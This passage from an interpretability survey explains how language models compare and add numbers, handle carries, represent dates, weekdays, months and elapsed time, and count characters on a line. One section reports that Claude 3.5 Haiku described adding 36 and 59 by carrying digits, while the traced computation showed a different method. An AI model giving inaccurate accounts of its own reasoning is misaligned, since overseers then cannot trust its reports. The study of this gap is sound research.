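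Other tasks do seem to depend on the curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" Moving the hidden state from one age to another along the curve made the most likely answer pass through the ages in between, whereas moving it along a straight line made the answer jump between ages that weren't neighbours.

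Ages have a simple order, just as the numbers in the comparison task do, so order alone doesn't make a straight direction sufficient. The more important difference is probably that Llama had to produce a particular age, whereas Qwen only had to determine which side of a boundary a pair was on. But some comparisons may use curves too. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses curved representations to compute how close a line of text is to its limit.

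### Close numbers, other formats and units

The detailed algorithm comes from tests on one model with one form of prompt. Nearly all the tests used two-digit numbers, and three-digit numbers appeared only in a check of how the model encodes each number. The numbers in the swaps differed by more than 10, so they never shared a first digit, and an algorithm that compared only first digits would have given the same answers. Qwen can tell that 48 is larger than 47, but the swaps don't establish how. The swaps also didn't include the mixed notations that Yuchi and colleagues studied.

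Units add another difficulty. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models to choose between quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, where 110 cm has the larger number but 1.2 m has the larger unit and is longer. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and dropped sharply when they were close.

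When Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths, the true ratio between the two lengths explained 69% of the variance in the model's preference overall, but only 2% among pairs within a factor of about 1.6. Two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, together explained 82% overall and 76% among the close pairs. If the units in a close pair differ, the two cues always conflict, because the larger unit must go with the smaller numeral.

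Interventions with DAS supported this account. Swapping activations in the subspaces for the differences in numerals and units changed the answer as predicted more often than swapping activations in the subspaces for the two lengths on a common scale. Each of the two difference subspaces had 512 dimensions, so they are much less specific than the plane in Qwen2.5. Still, the results suggest that these models rely more on comparing numerals and units separately than on first converting both lengths to the same unit.

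## How a model adds two numbers

Adding 36 and 59 takes more precision than comparing them, because the model must produce exactly 95. Researchers have worked out much of how small open models add numbers, but they disagree about whether the models follow an algorithm or combine many rules of thumb.

### Addition as rotation

The number 36 is at 6/10 of a turn on a circle of period 10, and 59 is at 9/10. Adding these gives 15/10, which is one full turn plus 5/10. The full turn doesn't change the position, so the circle gives 5, the last digit of 95, without any carrying.

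In degrees, the two positions are 216° and 324°. A model represents them as coordinates, and the formulas for adding two angles are

cos(α + β) = cos α × cos β − sin α × sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α × cos β + cos α × sin β

The coordinates are about (−0.81, −0.59) for 36 and (0.81, −0.59) for 59. The formulas give a cosine of −0.65 − 0.35 = −1 and a sine of −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. That point is at 180°, or half a turn, which represents the digit 5.

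These formulas multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, but the residual stream only adds. Adding the two points gives (0, −1.18), which lies at 270°, the average of the two angles rather than their sum. So some other part of the model, such as an MLP, has to do the multiplication or something equivalent.

If the sum of two numbers below 100 ends in 5, it could be any of 20 values: 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195. To choose between them, the model also needs a rough estimate of the sum. If the estimate is 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, and any estimate between 90 and 100 gives the same answer.

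A model could in principle add positions on a number line instead of using circles, but the positions would have to be extremely precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's states for the numbers 0 to 99 and got an R² of 0.997. When they used positions on this line to add numbers, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80%. Over this range, an R² of 0.997 means a typical error of about 1.6 per number, or about 2.2 for a sum of two. If the errors are roughly normal, though, the estimate would be within 5 of the true sum more than 95% of the time, which is close enough for a model that already has the last digit.

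### Slow and fast waves in GPT-2 XL

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar division of labour in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers first trained the model further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new sums right.

Zhou and colleagues then split each layer's contribution to the answer scores into waves. A slow (low-frequency) wave changes gradually across the possible answers, so it can raise the scores of all numbers near the right one. A fast (high-frequency) wave, with a period such as 2, 5 or 10, raises the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by that period. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers. The table shows the model's accuracy after the researchers removed the slow or fast waves from different parts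 of the model.

| Part of the model | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The mistakes fit the same pattern. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right, so it might answer 36 + 59 with 85 or 45. Without fast waves in attention, it missed by less than 6, so it might answer 93.

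Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines its last digit. But the MLPs must also help with the last digit, because the table shows that removing fast waves from both parts did far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

The model's earlier training on ordinary text also mattered. The same network, trained from a random start on nothing but sums, reached only 94.4% accuracy, showed no clear fast waves and was often off by one. GPT-2 small reached 54% when trained the same way, but 100% when given fixed initial number representations from the pre-trained GPT-2.

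### The Clock algorithm in GPT-J

The idea that transformers add by rotation comes from research on a much smaller model. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes how Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer trained on modular addition, in which sums start again from 0 at a fixed number, as hours do at 12. The model trained on only 30% of the possible pairs but eventually got all the others right. It added by rotating on several circles at once, a method now known as the Clock algorithm.

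Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J 6B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B use a version of this algorithm for ordinary addition, with each number represented as a helix. They worked out the most detail for GPT-J, which has 28 layers. For 36 + 59, their account is:

1. The hidden states at the tokens 36 and 59 represent each number as a helix.
2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last token.
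3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for 95.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn this helix into a high score for the token "95".

The main evidence is a patching experiment in which Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the hidden state at the last token with the state that the helix formula gives for the answer. At some layers, this nine-coordinate formula restored the right answer better than 27 principal components of the real state did.

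They also found that patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20 mainly pass on the helices of the two original numbers. Another five, nearly all in late layers, take the helix for the sum from earlier MLPs and write it to the output. Attention in GPT-2 XL seemed to determine the last digit, possibly because similar heads were passing on a result that MLPs had already computed.

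Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J could still solve 80% of the problems when they fixed all but 4,587 of its neurons, about 1%, at their average values. They described the input to each of these 4,587 neurons as a sum of periodic functions of the first number, the second number and the total. Replacing the real inputs with values from these formulas preserved about 75% of the performance.

The third step, in which two helices become one, is still unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use something like the angle formulas, but they couldn't find this calculation in the model. One alternative is the Pizza algorithm, which some small transformers use. It starts from half the combined angle and converts it to the full one. For 36 + 59, it would start from the 270° that plain addition gives and double it to 540°, which is the same position as 180°.

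The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. Its hidden states for numbers fit a helix well, but inserting the helix for the sum at the last token had less effect than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use modified or additional algorithms, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design.

When GPT-J gave a wrong sum, it was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. For 36 + 59, those answers would be 85 and 105. Kantamneni and Tegmark have a plausible explanation. The model's final scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so 85 and 105 also score highly when the answer is 95, and a general tilt towards smaller numbers favours 85. A forgotten carry would also give 85, but if that were the usual cause, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more.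 Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference, though this doesn't rule out carrying mistakes.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion by starting from neurons. They studied Llama 3 8B in most detail and found similar results in Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. The problems involved adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing numbers small enough to be single tokens.

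In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the model were enough to account for most of its performance on each arithmetic operation. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed simple patterns, which they call heuristics. For example, one neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and others responded when a number was even. Some neurons directly raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern, while others pass information to later layers.

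A toy example shows how such rules could solve 36 + 59. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every answer from 80 to 99, another to every answer from 90 to 109, and a third to every answer ending in 5. Then 95 gets three points, while 85, 92 and 105 get two each. The model outputs 95, although no single neuron has computed it.

An automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic. To check these labels, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that fitted a particular problem also reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number from heuristics that didn't fit. These tests are good evidence that the neurons matter for the problems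 their labels describe.

The heuristics explain mistakes less well. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected it to fail on problems that too few heuristics covered. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was only slightly weaker on the failed problems.

### Whether both accounts can hold

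*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into work that explains models' arithmetic as algorithms and work that explains it as heuristics. But the two groups studied some of the same models, including GPT-J, and may partly be describing the same neurons. Suppose a neuron's input varies with the sum as a wave of period 10, and the neuron activates only near the wave's peaks. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading the period-10 circle, while Nikankin and colleagues would describe it as a rule for sums that end in, say, 5. If the wave had a long period instead, the neuron would look like a rule for a range of sums.

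The main disagreement is about whether the rules form one system that treats all numbers alike. A researcher could test this by turning the fast circles for 36 to the positions for 37 while leaving the rough size alone. The Clock account predicts that 36 + 59 would then give 96, and that the same turn would raise the last digit of every other sum by one, with 9 becoming 0. If the model had instead learned a separate rule for each situation, the turn would probably work for some pairs and fail for others.

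Another good test would be to train a model on text with certain sums removed. If the model has learned an algorithm, it should also add the missing pairs correctly, as the small transformer did. Accuracy alone is weak evidence of an algorithm in an ordinary language model, which has probably seen most two-digit sums many times and could have memorized them.

The evidence suggests that both accounts are partly right. The helix describes much of the information that GPT-J's neurons receive, and the heuristics describe when neurons respond to it. But the wave formulas lost about a quarter of the performance, so some of the rules may not fit waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark also acknowledge that some of the neuron patterns Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B look different from those in GPT-J. On the other hand, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that Llama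 3.1 8B reuses one addition mechanism for plain numbers, months and hours, which would be surprising if it had learned a separate set of rules for each.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku and its explanation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, adds 36 and 59. The researchers approximated the model's MLPs with a large set of features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable pattern, and traced which features contributed to the answer. They found two parallel paths.

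The model adds 36 and 59 using two paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup feature", which responds to that combination and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together, the two paths give 95.

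The split resembles the one in GPT-2 XL, but the lookup feature is closer to a heuristic than to a rotation. It works like one entry in a memorised addition table. A complete set of such entries would give the same last digits as rotating a circle, so the two descriptions are again hard to tell apart by their results.

The lookup feature was also active outside written sums, such as in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The volume numbers count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the last digit again comes from 6 + 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This shows that the feature affects the answer and that the model can use a memorised rule in very different contexts.

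The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Adding 6 and 9 roughly matches the lookup feature, but the trace shows a rough estimate of the whole sum instead of a carry and an addition of the tens. The researchers found the same features when they traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation.

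Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but developed its way of calculating separately during training. Its explanation would then describe how people usually add rather than what the model did. However, Anthropic says that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that the tools may introduce artefacts. A carry could therefore have played a part that the researchers didn't see.

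### Carries in longer sums

Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Nikankin and colleagues, studied models that can write 95, the sum of 36 and 59, as a single token. A model that writes one digit at a time has to write the 9 before the 5. The tens digits, 3 and 5, add up to only 8, so the model must account for the carry from 6 + 9 before it writes the first digit.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that models handle this with a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

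carry potential = (sum of the next column to the right) / 10 + (sum of the column after that) / 100 + …

For the first digit of 36 + 59, the carry potential is 15/10, or 1.5. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. According to Wen and colleagues, the model estimates the carry potential with some error before rounding it down. A small error doesn't change the carry when the carry potential is 1.5, but in 36 + 54 it is exactly 1.0. If the model estimated it as 0.97, it would round down to 0 and start its answer with 8 instead of 9.

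If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of a wrong carry is

*Q*(*d*/σ) + *Q*((1 − *d*)/σ)

Here *d* is the part of the carry potential after the decimal point, and *Q*(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. With σ = 0.05, the formula gives an error rate of about 2% at a carry potential of 0.9 and practically zero at 1.5.

Wen and colleagues tested the idea on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes each digit as a separate token. Errors were most common when the carry potential was close to a whole number and least common when it was about halfway between two whole numbers. The formula fitted the error rates with an R² of 0.80 and a σ of about 0.05. At the fifth digit of the answer, 657 of 705 wrong digits (93%) were off by one.

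In one example, the correct sum was 1,315,288,899,060, but the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The column at the first wrong digit adds up to 18, and the columns to its right give a carry potential of 0.899. Because this is below 1, the carry should have been 0 and the digit 8. The model wrote 9, as if the carry potential had reached 1.

The estimated σ rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five. With a σ of 0.25, the formula gives an error rate of nearly 5% even at a carry potential of 1.5. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern of errors on sums of three numbers, with σ values of 0.05 and 0.07, respectively.

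To find the weak point in the calculation, Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the column sum (ignoring tens) from Qwen3-4B's last layer and another to read the carry potential. They got 96.0% of digits right when they combined the first probe's reading with the true carry, and 90.5% when they combined the true column sum with the second probe's reading. The model's state therefore seems to represent the column sum more reliably than the carry, which supports their explanation of the errors.

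They also moved hidden states along a line from the average state for one digit to the average state for the next. States close to a boundary switched digits after a smaller push than states far from one. This is weaker evidence, because they show only four cases and moved the states just before the model picks a digit. At that point, moving a state towards the average for "5" should favour "5" whether or not the model represents a carry potential.

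Wen and colleagues attribute the errors in the estimate to neural noise, but they ran the model so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. The noise must therefore come from differences between problems, which are unclear. The model may neglect columns far to the right, which would also cause mistakes near whole numbers. However, this would make it miss carries, and in the example above it added one that wasn't there.

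A wrong answer alone doesn't show which part of the calculation failed. For 36 + 59, a missed carry would produce 85 instead of 95, and so would GPT-J's most common type of mistake. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no link between such mistakes and carrying in GPT-J, while most of Qwen3-4B's mistakes seem to come from the carry.

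## Dates, durations and calendar arithmetic

The mechanisms in the last section add plain numbers, but many everyday calculations involve time, which comes in several forms. The year 1969 is a position on a timeline, August is a position in a repeating cycle, and three hours is a duration. Time also passes during a conversation, such as a week between a user's messages, and the text may not record it.

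Dates, durations and cycles each have their own arithmetic. Adding a duration to a date gives another date, and subtracting one date from another gives a duration, but adding two dates, such as 1969 and 1970, is meaningless. In a cycle such as the months of the year, counting forward far enough leads back to the start, so February comes both before and after August. Researchers have learned a fair amount about how models represent dates and cycles, but much less about how they represent durations and elapsed time.

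### Positions on a timeline

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Gurnee and Tegmark provided early evidence that language models represent release dates. They trained linear probes to predict when songs, films and books came out from Llama 2's hidden states for their titles. Modell (2026) reused this data with Llama 2 7B in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*. The 29,503 works date from 1950 to 2020. Prompts such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" contain no date, so the model must have learned this information in training, although the artist's name alone would give a rough date.

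Modell's probe finds the functions of the year that it can predict best from the hidden states. At every layer, the best-predicted function was very close to the year itself, which supports the earlier finding. Other functions picked out individual decades, but the probe predicted them less accurately (R² of 0.34 to 0.44 in layer 16). A single straight direction can separate earlier years from later ones but can't single out a decade such as the 1980s, so the states for different years must lie on a curve.

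Modell then pushed the state at a title's last token towards the curve's position for a chosen year. This made the model more likely to give a release date near that year, with the largest effects around layers 8 and 14 and no effect from about layer 20 onwards. But the push was 100 times as large as the fitted curve implies, so the result doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the curve.

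Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked twelve models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They compared the ratings with a measure that compresses time more the further a year is from 2025. It takes the logarithm of each year's distance from 2025, then finds the difference between the logarithms if both years are on the same side of 2025 and adds them if they are on opposite sides. By this measure, 2005 and 2015 are as far apart as 1825 and 1925. This measure fitted most models' ratings best. When the prompt presented the same numerals as numbers instead of years, ordinary logarithmic distance usually fitted best.

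Li and colleagues conclude that larger models set up a subjective reference point in time, but the evidence for this is weaker. They chose the reference year, 2025, themselves. When they looked for the years each model distinguished most sharply, only five models gave a fairly clear result, ranging from 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B to 2024 for GPT-4o. Their distance measure also puts 1925 and 2125 more than twice as far apart as 1525 and 2015, so it could fit the models' ratings well just because models rate past and future years as unlike. Text-embedding models grouped distant years in a similar way, perhaps because people have written little that distinguishes 2400 from 2401.

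The internal evidence has a similar weakness. In Qwen2.5 models, linear probes recovered ordinary logarithmic distance in early layers and the distance based on 2025 in later ones. Li and colleagues probed the models just before they wrote their ratings, so the later layers may only have encoded the rating.

### The current year

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested more directly how models represent the present. One of their tasks asks for the current year. The other uses grammar. After "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was", and after a future year it should continue with "will". The year at which present and future verbs become more likely than past ones is the model's implied current year. Across 13 models without chat training, it missed the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. In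 the OLMo 2 models, the stated year settled close to the end of the data only after fine-tuning on example conversations.

The year implied by the model's verb tense and the year it states seem to come from different mechanisms. In OLMo 2 7B, distributed alignment search (DAS) found a single direction that controls the verb tense, at the year's last token in layers 4 to 22. In early layers, swaps along this direction also worked more than 90% of the time with four-digit numbers that weren't years, so the direction may represent the number's size rather than anything specific to time. For the stated year, van Adrichem and colleagues disabled parts of the model at one token at a time and found that the tokens that mattered changed with the wording of the question.

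They then tried to make OLMo 2 1B treat a different year as the present. The table compares putting the target year in the system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) with editing the weights that link years to verb tenses.

| Target year | System prompt: stated year | System prompt: year implied by tense | Tense edit: stated year | Tense edit: year implied by tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
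| 1988 | 1988 | 2022 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2023 | 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2030 | 2023 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 |

When the system prompt sets the year to 2223, the model gives 2223 as the current year but still writes about 2100 in the future tense. Across 351 target years set this way, the year the model stated matched the target exactly 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses did so only 1.7% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B did best on tense among the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 models in the study, at 53.3%. Anyone who wants to read a model's "current year" from its hidden states would therefore have to decide whether they mean the stated year or the one implied by tense.

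### Straighter timelines and better answers

Bhatia and colleagues tested whether models with a more orderly internal timeline reason better about dates, using 15,000 questions in five languages about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. They measured how well a linear readout could recover dates from each model's hidden states, then correlated this with accuracy across models. The correlation was 0.77 in English and 0.75 in Chinese, but only 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and 0.10 in Hausa. In Hausa and Arabic, the tokenizer seemed to matter more. The more it broke up dates, the worse the models did on date arithmetic, with correlations of −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic.

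Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that these results are correlational. Better training could produce both a straighter timeline and better answers. Some accuracy scores are also odd. In English, Qwen3 14B got 19.0% while the smaller Qwen3 4B got 54.7%, and GPT-4o did better in Arabic (71.3%) than in English (54.3%). The scores may partly reflect how well each model followed the instructions for answering.

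Large open models now make few errors on simple date calculations. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) gave five models 70 short problems with explicit dates, such as calculating 30-day intervals or deciding whether an event had already happened. Four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, got 69 or 70 right. The tests didn't examine hidden states, so they don't show whether these models' internal timelines are straighter.

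### The circle of weekdays

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B place the days of the week and the months of the year, which both repeat, in order around circles. Both models could answer prompts such as "Four months from January is", and Engels and colleagues argued that the models used the circles to do so. GPT-2 also had the circles but could hardly do the tasks, so having the circles isn't enough to do calendar arithmetic.

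Engels and colleagues also noticed that phrases about earlier or later times of day moved a weekday's state slightly towards the neighbouring day. This suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, with Monday evening part of the way to Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. The time of day moved a state by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts.

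Shifting the model's internal state for a weekday halfway toward the next day changed the hour it predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. Gupta and colleagues found another direction by comparing late and early times, and a shift of the same size along it changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to store the time of day almost entirely separately from the day of the week.

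The spaces between the days on the circle don't seem to represent uncertainty either. When a sentence left it unclear whether the day was Monday or Tuesday, the model's state usually stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. When Gupta and colleagues pushed early-layer states around the circle at a constant speed, the later layers changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. Wurgaft and colleagues had seen smoother changes on the same circle, but they intervened close to the output. The circle therefore looks more like seven separate states in a ring than a continuous dial, at least in the early layers. Days of the week are discrete, so the result may not apply to quantities such as age.

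### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It uses this method even though it also represents the months in a circle, where a half turn from August would reach February without involving the number 14.

The tests covered months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and plain sums. For steps of up to one full cycle, the model answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions correctly. Most of its mistakes came when the answer wrapped around to the start of the cycle, as in two months after December.

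For each task, Feucht and colleagues used DAS to train separate subspaces at the prompt's last token for the starting point, the number of steps to add and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting point or the number of steps changed the answer as predicted more than 95% of the time in all three calendar tasks. After that MLP, swapping either input worked much less often, while swapping the answer worked almost every time, which places the calculation in layer 18. A circle of months or days didn't reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, too late for the model to have used it in this step.

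The clearest evidence comes from patching between tasks. Two months after January and fourteen months after January are both March, but the sums are 3 and 15. If the model rotated around the month circle, both questions should produce the same state. Feucht and colleagues copied the answer subspace from month questions into plain sums, and the model output different numbers for questions with different sums, even when the answer was the same month. For six months after August, the patch made 14 (8 + 6) more likely.

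The patch produced the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never produced a month. The extra 100 may appear because calendar questions involve only small sums, so the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds digit. Patching in the other direction also worked. Copying the state for 6 + 8 into a month question made the model answer "February", and patches into month questions succeeded about as often as the model answered ordinary questions correctly. DAS wasn't trained on these swaps between tasks, so they are better evidence of a shared mechanism than the high scores within each task.

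The method also showed where some mistakes arise. Twenty months after October, for example, gives a sum of 30, which the model should convert to June. For month questions the model got wrong, patching into a plain sum revealed the correct total in 63% of interventions. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how the model does this conversion.

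### Twenty-eight neurons

To see how layer 18 adds, Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons whose output falls largely within the answer subspace. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Switching off these neurons cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the same MLP cut it only to 86%.

The neurons form groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, like the Fourier features for plain numbers. For example, one neuron with a period of 10 responds the same way to 06:00 and 16:00. Two others track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off just these two shifted probability from the correct month to the months next to it.

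Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of the hidden state. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading for the starting point and the other for the number of steps. This may be the multiplication that adding by rotation requires, which Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find in GPT-J. For plain sums, though, both readings respond to both numbers, so the explanation is less complete.

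Feucht and colleagues also trained probes for the circles on plain sums, then used them to change the internal sum in calendar questions. For example, changing the 7 in "four months after March" to 6 should give June instead of July. This worked across the tasks, but only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, where some of the researchers work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Later layers may also use information that the circles don't capture.

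The study covers one 2024 model and only counting forward. It didn't include questions such as which month comes four months before July, or how many months separate July from September.

### Training only the circles

If the model adds with these circles, making them more precise might make its answers more accurate. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, using questions with steps of up to 95 months. The original model answered 36.3% of them correctly, a much lower score than in the earlier study because most of the questions wrap around the year several times.

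Todd and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights on questions with sums up to 24. The training only moved the states for the starting month and the number of months closer to evenly spaced points on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, and never used the correct month as a target. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary training on the correct answers. Both figures cover all 1,074 questions, including the 210 used for training, but accuracy also improved on sums above 24.

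However, the sharper circles alone didn't account for the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied them from the trained model into the original, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. Training the circles must therefore have changed something else that affects the answer. This fits the earlier evidence that the model often adds correctly but goes wrong when it converts the sum to a month.

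### Lengths of time

Few studies have examined how models represent a stated duration such as three hours. The "six months" in Feucht and colleagues' questions is a duration, and their swaps show that Llama uses it. But the model may treat it as six steps without representing how long six months is. Their experiments didn't test whether "two weeks" and "fourteen days" produce the same internal value.

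Language models may not represent durations in a common unit, because in Cacioli's tests changing the unit altered the hidden states more than changing the duration did. A useful next experiment would patch the hidden states for "two weeks" into a question about days and check whether the model adds 14 or 2.

### Time elapsed in a conversation

A language model does no computation while it waits for a user to reply. If two conversations contain the same text, the model receives the same input whether the user replied after a minute or a week. It can infer the delay only from clues such as timestamps.

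A model can keep track of how much text has passed since something happened. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this with documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. They trained linear probes on ten small open models to predict how many sentences had passed since each switch. Random guessing among the three possible values would be right a third of the time. The probes were right 84% to 96% of the time for language and 40% to 53% for topic.

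The two counts are partly separate. Removing the subspace for the language count removed 84% of the probe's above-chance accuracy for language, while removing the topic subspace removed only 1.6%. When Zhang and Marin-Llobet moved states from one count to another, the probe returned the new value 94.2% of the time. They tested whether one such change, from one sentence since a language switch to two, affected the models' choice between English and German continuations, and found no consistent effect. The models did respond to the schedule of switches, so they must have used related information in some form. These are counts of sentences, so they provide little evidence about how models represent minutes or hours.

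Tests of clock time have so far relied on models' written answers. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed six open models two chatbot replies and asked which had taken longer to generate. Without timestamps, accuracy ranged from 66.8% for Qwen2.5 7B to 91.5% for QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. The researchers then added timestamps that gave the longer reply the shorter time. QwQ-32B followed the timestamps in 99.2% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in only 26.8%.

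Wang and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the models have some awareness of the passage of time. A simpler explanation is that, since the models were comparing finished replies, they sensibly inferred time from the length of the text, which doesn't require an internal clock.

A model may also know how much time has passed and not act on it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether models' decisions to use tools match people's judgments about how much time matters. Adding a note such as "2 minutes passed" to each message made no difference for most models and improved the match by only 1% to 4% for a few. Because these notes gave the elapsed time directly, the difficulty can't have been only in subtracting one timestamp from another.

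More recent models often look up the time when they need it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, four models with visible reasoning resumed conversations after a break. When the user's message didn't include the date, the models called a clock tool in 157 of 168 replies.

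## Running counts and remembered sizes

Some quantities are not stated as numerals in the text. Examples include the sentence counts discussed in the last section, the number of characters on a line, and the population of a town named in a prompt. A model has to work out the character count from the text, but it has to recall the population from training.

### Fitting a word on a line

Source code, old emails and scanned documents often limit each line to a fixed number of characters. To continue such a text, a model must predict a newline whenever the next word won't fit. People can see how much room is left, but a model receives only tokens, which aren't labelled with their lengths. Gurnee and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem.

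In one prompt, the limit is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs 10 characters with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should end the line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which needs only 5 characters and fits.

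The prompt doesn't state the line-length limit. Its two earlier lines have 49 and 47 characters, and one more word would have brought the 49-character line to 53. So the limit could be anything from 49 to 52, and at 52 "aluminum." would just fit. Haiku still gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues didn't establish how the model turns the earlier lines into one estimate of the limit.

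### The character count as a curve

The model's initial list of values for each token already encodes the token's length, and the count starts from these lengths. Attention heads in the first layer then estimate the count roughly, in effect by multiplying the number of tokens since the last newline by about four characters, and adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. If the tokenizer cut the 42 characters into eight tokens, the rough estimate would be 32, and the adjustment for long words such as "element" would raise it. Each head covers a different stretch of the line. The summed outputs of five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

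Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. In these six dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three.

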